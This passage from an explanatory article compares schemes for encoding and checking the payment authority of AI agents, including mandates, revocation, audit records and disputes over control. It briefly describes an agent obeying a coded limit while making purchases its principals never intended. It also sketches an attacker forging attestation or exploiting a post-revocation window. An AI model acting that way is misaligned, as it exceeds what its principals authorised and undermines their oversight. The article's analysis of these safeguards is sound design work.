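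| Wording | A thief with a stolen signing key runs a modified agent and forges its report | The verifier breaks down, but the software is unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| "while the approved software is running" | Permission has ended, but nobody knows | Permission continues |
| "while the bank holds a valid, recent report" | Permission appears to continue | Permission ends when the last report becomes too old |
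| "until the finance committee withdraws permission, which it may do if attestation fails" | Permission continues until the committee acts | Permission continues until the committee acts |

The second wording is the easiest for a computer to apply, but it substitutes the report for what the board cares about. The company could combine the first two wordings, so that the agent may pay only if the approved software is running and the bank holds a valid report. However, a breakdown at the verifier could then stop the company's payments.

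A company should remain responsible for its agent even when a check on the agent fails. Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), proposed by Blycha and colleagues, attributes a system's acts to its registered record as long as a check confirms that the running system is the registered one. If an attacker modifies the agent, the check fails, but the company still deployed it. *Agreements in the era of agentic AI*, published by the UK technology trade association techUK, reports that British regulators have said an organisation keeps its legal responsibility when it delegates work to an agent.

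### Three proposals for encoding authority

AULA, Provable Authority and the Certificate of Action all try to put information about authority into a form that computers can check.

AULA would register each agent as a "legal object" linked to an identified person or organisation. A program called the legal interlock would check each action against the agent's machine-readable mandate. It could allow or refuse the action, forward it to another system that has the missing information, or refer it to a responsible person.

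Provable Authority, designed at the company ChainIT, starts from a versioned record of who may act for an organisation, for what purpose and within what limits. Before each payment, the system checks the current version and issues a credential that works once, for that payment only.

*Certificate of Action* proposes a signed record of why an agent acted, under what authority and within which policy. It builds on the technology behind legally recognised electronic signatures. For example, a time-stamping service can sign a hash of the record together with the time, so a company cannot backdate reasons it wrote after a dispute began.

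### Who issues the mandate

In AULA, the people or organisations responsible for deploying an agent sign its mandate, and the agent is not a party to it. The registry records who the signatories are and in what capacity they act. Another mandate, for the whole organisation, contains its reporting lines and rules, so the invented company could enter the board's €25,000 limit there, much as it could in EBL-Core's root policy.

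Blackburn and colleagues focus more on where the director's power comes from. In their example, the governing body of a fictional company, Acme, lets its finance director, Jane, approve payments of up to $100,000, but requires a second approver above $25,000. It also lets her give a purchasing agent power over payments of up to $5,000 each, and $25,000 a month in total, to approved cloud-service vendors. The agent cannot pass this power on.

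The agent can pay a $3,800 invoice without asking anyone. For a $50,000 invoice from a new vendor, it can only prepare the payment, and Jane and a second person must approve the exact details. Their approval doesn't increase the agent's limit, and someone without authority cannot authorize the payment by clicking "approve". If the invented company had recorded its board's limit this way, the system would have held the €48,000 payment until someone with sufficient authority approved it.

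The Certificate of Action records the scope of authority that applied when the agent acted, so it is only as reliable as the source of that scope. If the company copies the director's policy into the certificate, the certificate will record the wrong limit.

### How revocation reaches the agent

Suppose Acme withdraws the agent's authority at 10:01. The message has to reach every system that might still accept the agent's payments.

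AULA sends the withdrawal to the agent's interlock and to those of the organisations it deals with. It also cancels every credential the agent has passed to sub-agents. A counterparty that does not receive the message will keep accepting the agent until the agent's credential expires. The withdrawal cannot stop a copy of the agent made outside the scheme. Members of the scheme would refuse to deal with that copy, but others might accept it. AULA separately records when the authority ended and when the agent stopped, so a court can see how long the gap lasted.

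Provable Authority lets a verifier use either a live check or a recent signed snapshot of the authority's status. It accepts a snapshot only if

current time − time of issue ≤ min(limit for this level of risk, limit in the authority policy).

If the limits are 60 and 15 minutes, a bank with a snapshot from 10:00 could keep accepting the agent's authority until 10:15, even though Acme withdrew it at 10:01. In that time, an attacker controlling the agent could make five payments of $5,000 and use up the monthly allowance of $25,000. The allowance limits the loss, and a shorter time limit would give the attacker less time. Blackburn and colleagues require a live check for risky payments, such as those to new payees.

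A Certificate of Action is made when the agent acts, so withdrawing authority afterwards cannot prevent that action. Electronic signature systems can revoke the certificate for a signing key, but this shows only that people should no longer trust the key. The key may still be secure when the board withdraws the agent's authority, so the system would need to check that authority separately before each action.

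Even if these systems revoke authority immediately, the company may still be bound in its dealings with outsiders, because apparent authority can outlast actual authority. Blycha and colleagues suggest that the parties agree to treat a revocation sent through AULA as notice. They acknowledge that legislation determines whether it counts as notice to anyone who has not signed such an agreement.

### When people dispute the wording

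AULA lets a lawyer pair a sentence in ordinary language with a rule in code, and the two need not mean the same thing. In one example, a clause requires an agent to act "as a good agent", and the paired rule makes the agent contact its principal five times a day for instructions on how many cinema tickets to buy. Programmers don't have to turn good conduct into a formula, but an agent could obey the rule and still act badly.

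Suppose the invented company's mandate allows "reasonable purchases in the ordinary course of business", paired with a limit of €50,000. The agent orders a €48,000 sculpture for the lobby, and the interlock allows the order because it is below the limit. If a court later decided that the sculpture was not an ordinary purchase, the order would have exceeded the mandate, because under AULA's default rule the ordinary language prevails in such a dispute.

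The parties can agree that the code prevails instead. They can also appoint a person or an AI model to judge each proposed action against the ordinary wording. If that judge objected to the sculpture, the system could refer the order to a responsible person before anyone was bound. This restores some human judgement but takes time. Blycha and colleagues concede that AULA can record that a person approved something without thinking, but cannot prevent it.

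Provable Authority evaluates fixed conditions and refers conflicting evidence or questions of judgement to an authorised reviewer. The reviewer can release or refuse the payment, but a court does not have to accept the company's reading of its authority record. Blackburn and colleagues state that their records do not guarantee that a transaction is enforceable or that a court will admit the records as evidence.

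The Certificate of Action could help a court more than a bare log because it preserves the policy and the context of the decision. Its stated aims include helping people contest decisions that agents make about them. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, so a signed explanation is weak evidence of what caused the decision.

*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes moving the decision itself onto a blockchain. Separate parts of the system would set rules, carry out tasks in TEEs and judge the results. Hard cases would go to a "Judicial DAO", a body that operates through rules on the blockchain. Ruan acknowledges that the theory does not yet explain when all participants would have reason to accept the DAO's rulings. A supplier who had never joined the system would have little reason to accept them.

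### Speed, portability and traceability

A company that pays 200 invoices a day cannot ask its board about each one. With a machine-readable mandate, the board makes the ordinary decisions in advance and people handle only the exceptions. This works only if there are few exceptions, so AULA lets a company limit how many cases reach a person. If too many arrive, AULA can narrow the agent's powers or require a second approver.

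A portable, signed mandate could help with the dispute over banks and their customers' agents by showing any participating bank what the customer had authorised the agent to do. Banks could still refuse to admit agents, and the parties first have to agree on a format. IETF's *AAE* (2026), another draft, divides a mandate into permitted actions, constraints and a period of validity. AULA's protocol for presenting authority has no detailed technical specification yet. Blackburn and colleagues acknowledge that existing payment networks do not generally accept their credentials, so each network needs its own adapter.

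The case for traceability is the strongest. Artificial Lawyer's *Accountability by Design in Agentic Contract Management* (2026) points out that audits require assurance that whoever committed a company had the authority, and that existing controls assume a person signed something. A versioned record would show an auditor which limits the company had recorded on the day of the payment, who set them and what had changed since. Writing the record might also have led the invented company to notice that its board and finance director had set different limits.

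The people making this case often have a commercial interest in it. Five ChainIT executives wrote Provable Authority. Its design relies on the company's patents and patent applications, and the company's payment service would enforce it. Ruan's system uses its own digital token. The AULA paper cites a provisional patent application from the company LexChip for enforcing such mandates in hardware. The designs may still be sound, but there is little independent evidence that they work. Blackburn and colleagues illustrate theirs with the Acme example and report no tests. Blycha and colleagues have simulations under way but no results yet, and they say that their claims to prevent certain failures still need a formal specification and an explicit account of possible attacks.

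### Open-textured rules and contested powers

Some rules lose part of their meaning when a programmer encodes them. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called such rules open-textured. His example was a ban on vehicles in a park, which clearly covers cars but may or may not cover roller skates. A board might let a director approve "routine purchases up to €25,000". A programmer can encode the amount easily but may leave out "routine", and an agent could then spend €24,000 on something the board would not consider routine. The *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft from the standards group Decentralized Identity Foundation, warns of this gap between what the person granting authority meant and what the system records.

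More careful drafting can narrow the gap. A company could list permitted types of purchase and refer everything else to a person. This would block the racehorse purchase but also delay the first order from a useful new supplier. Encoded mandates therefore suit routine transactions, such as repeat invoices, better than unusual ones.

A dispute over who holds power is harder to deal with. Suppose the invented company's shareholders vote to replace the board, but the old directors say that too few shareholders attended for the vote to count. Each board orders the registry to recognise its own mandates and revoke the other's. Both boards can sign their orders, so checking the signatures cannot show which is the real board.

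The operator must then make a choice with immediate effects. If it follows the old board, that board's agents can keep spending the company's money. If it follows the new board, it acts on a vote that a court may declare invalid. If it suspends all the agents, suppliers and staff may go unpaid. AULA does not accept agents with ambiguous ownership, but this rule cannot resolve a disagreement that arises after registration.

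Blycha and colleagues propose that the operators who maintain these mandates owe a court or regulator duties that the parties could not remove by contract. This safeguard is sensible because whoever controls the register could otherwise decide the dispute in practice before a court heard it. A court could order the operator to let the agents pay wages and existing invoices while it decided which board was entitled to run the company.
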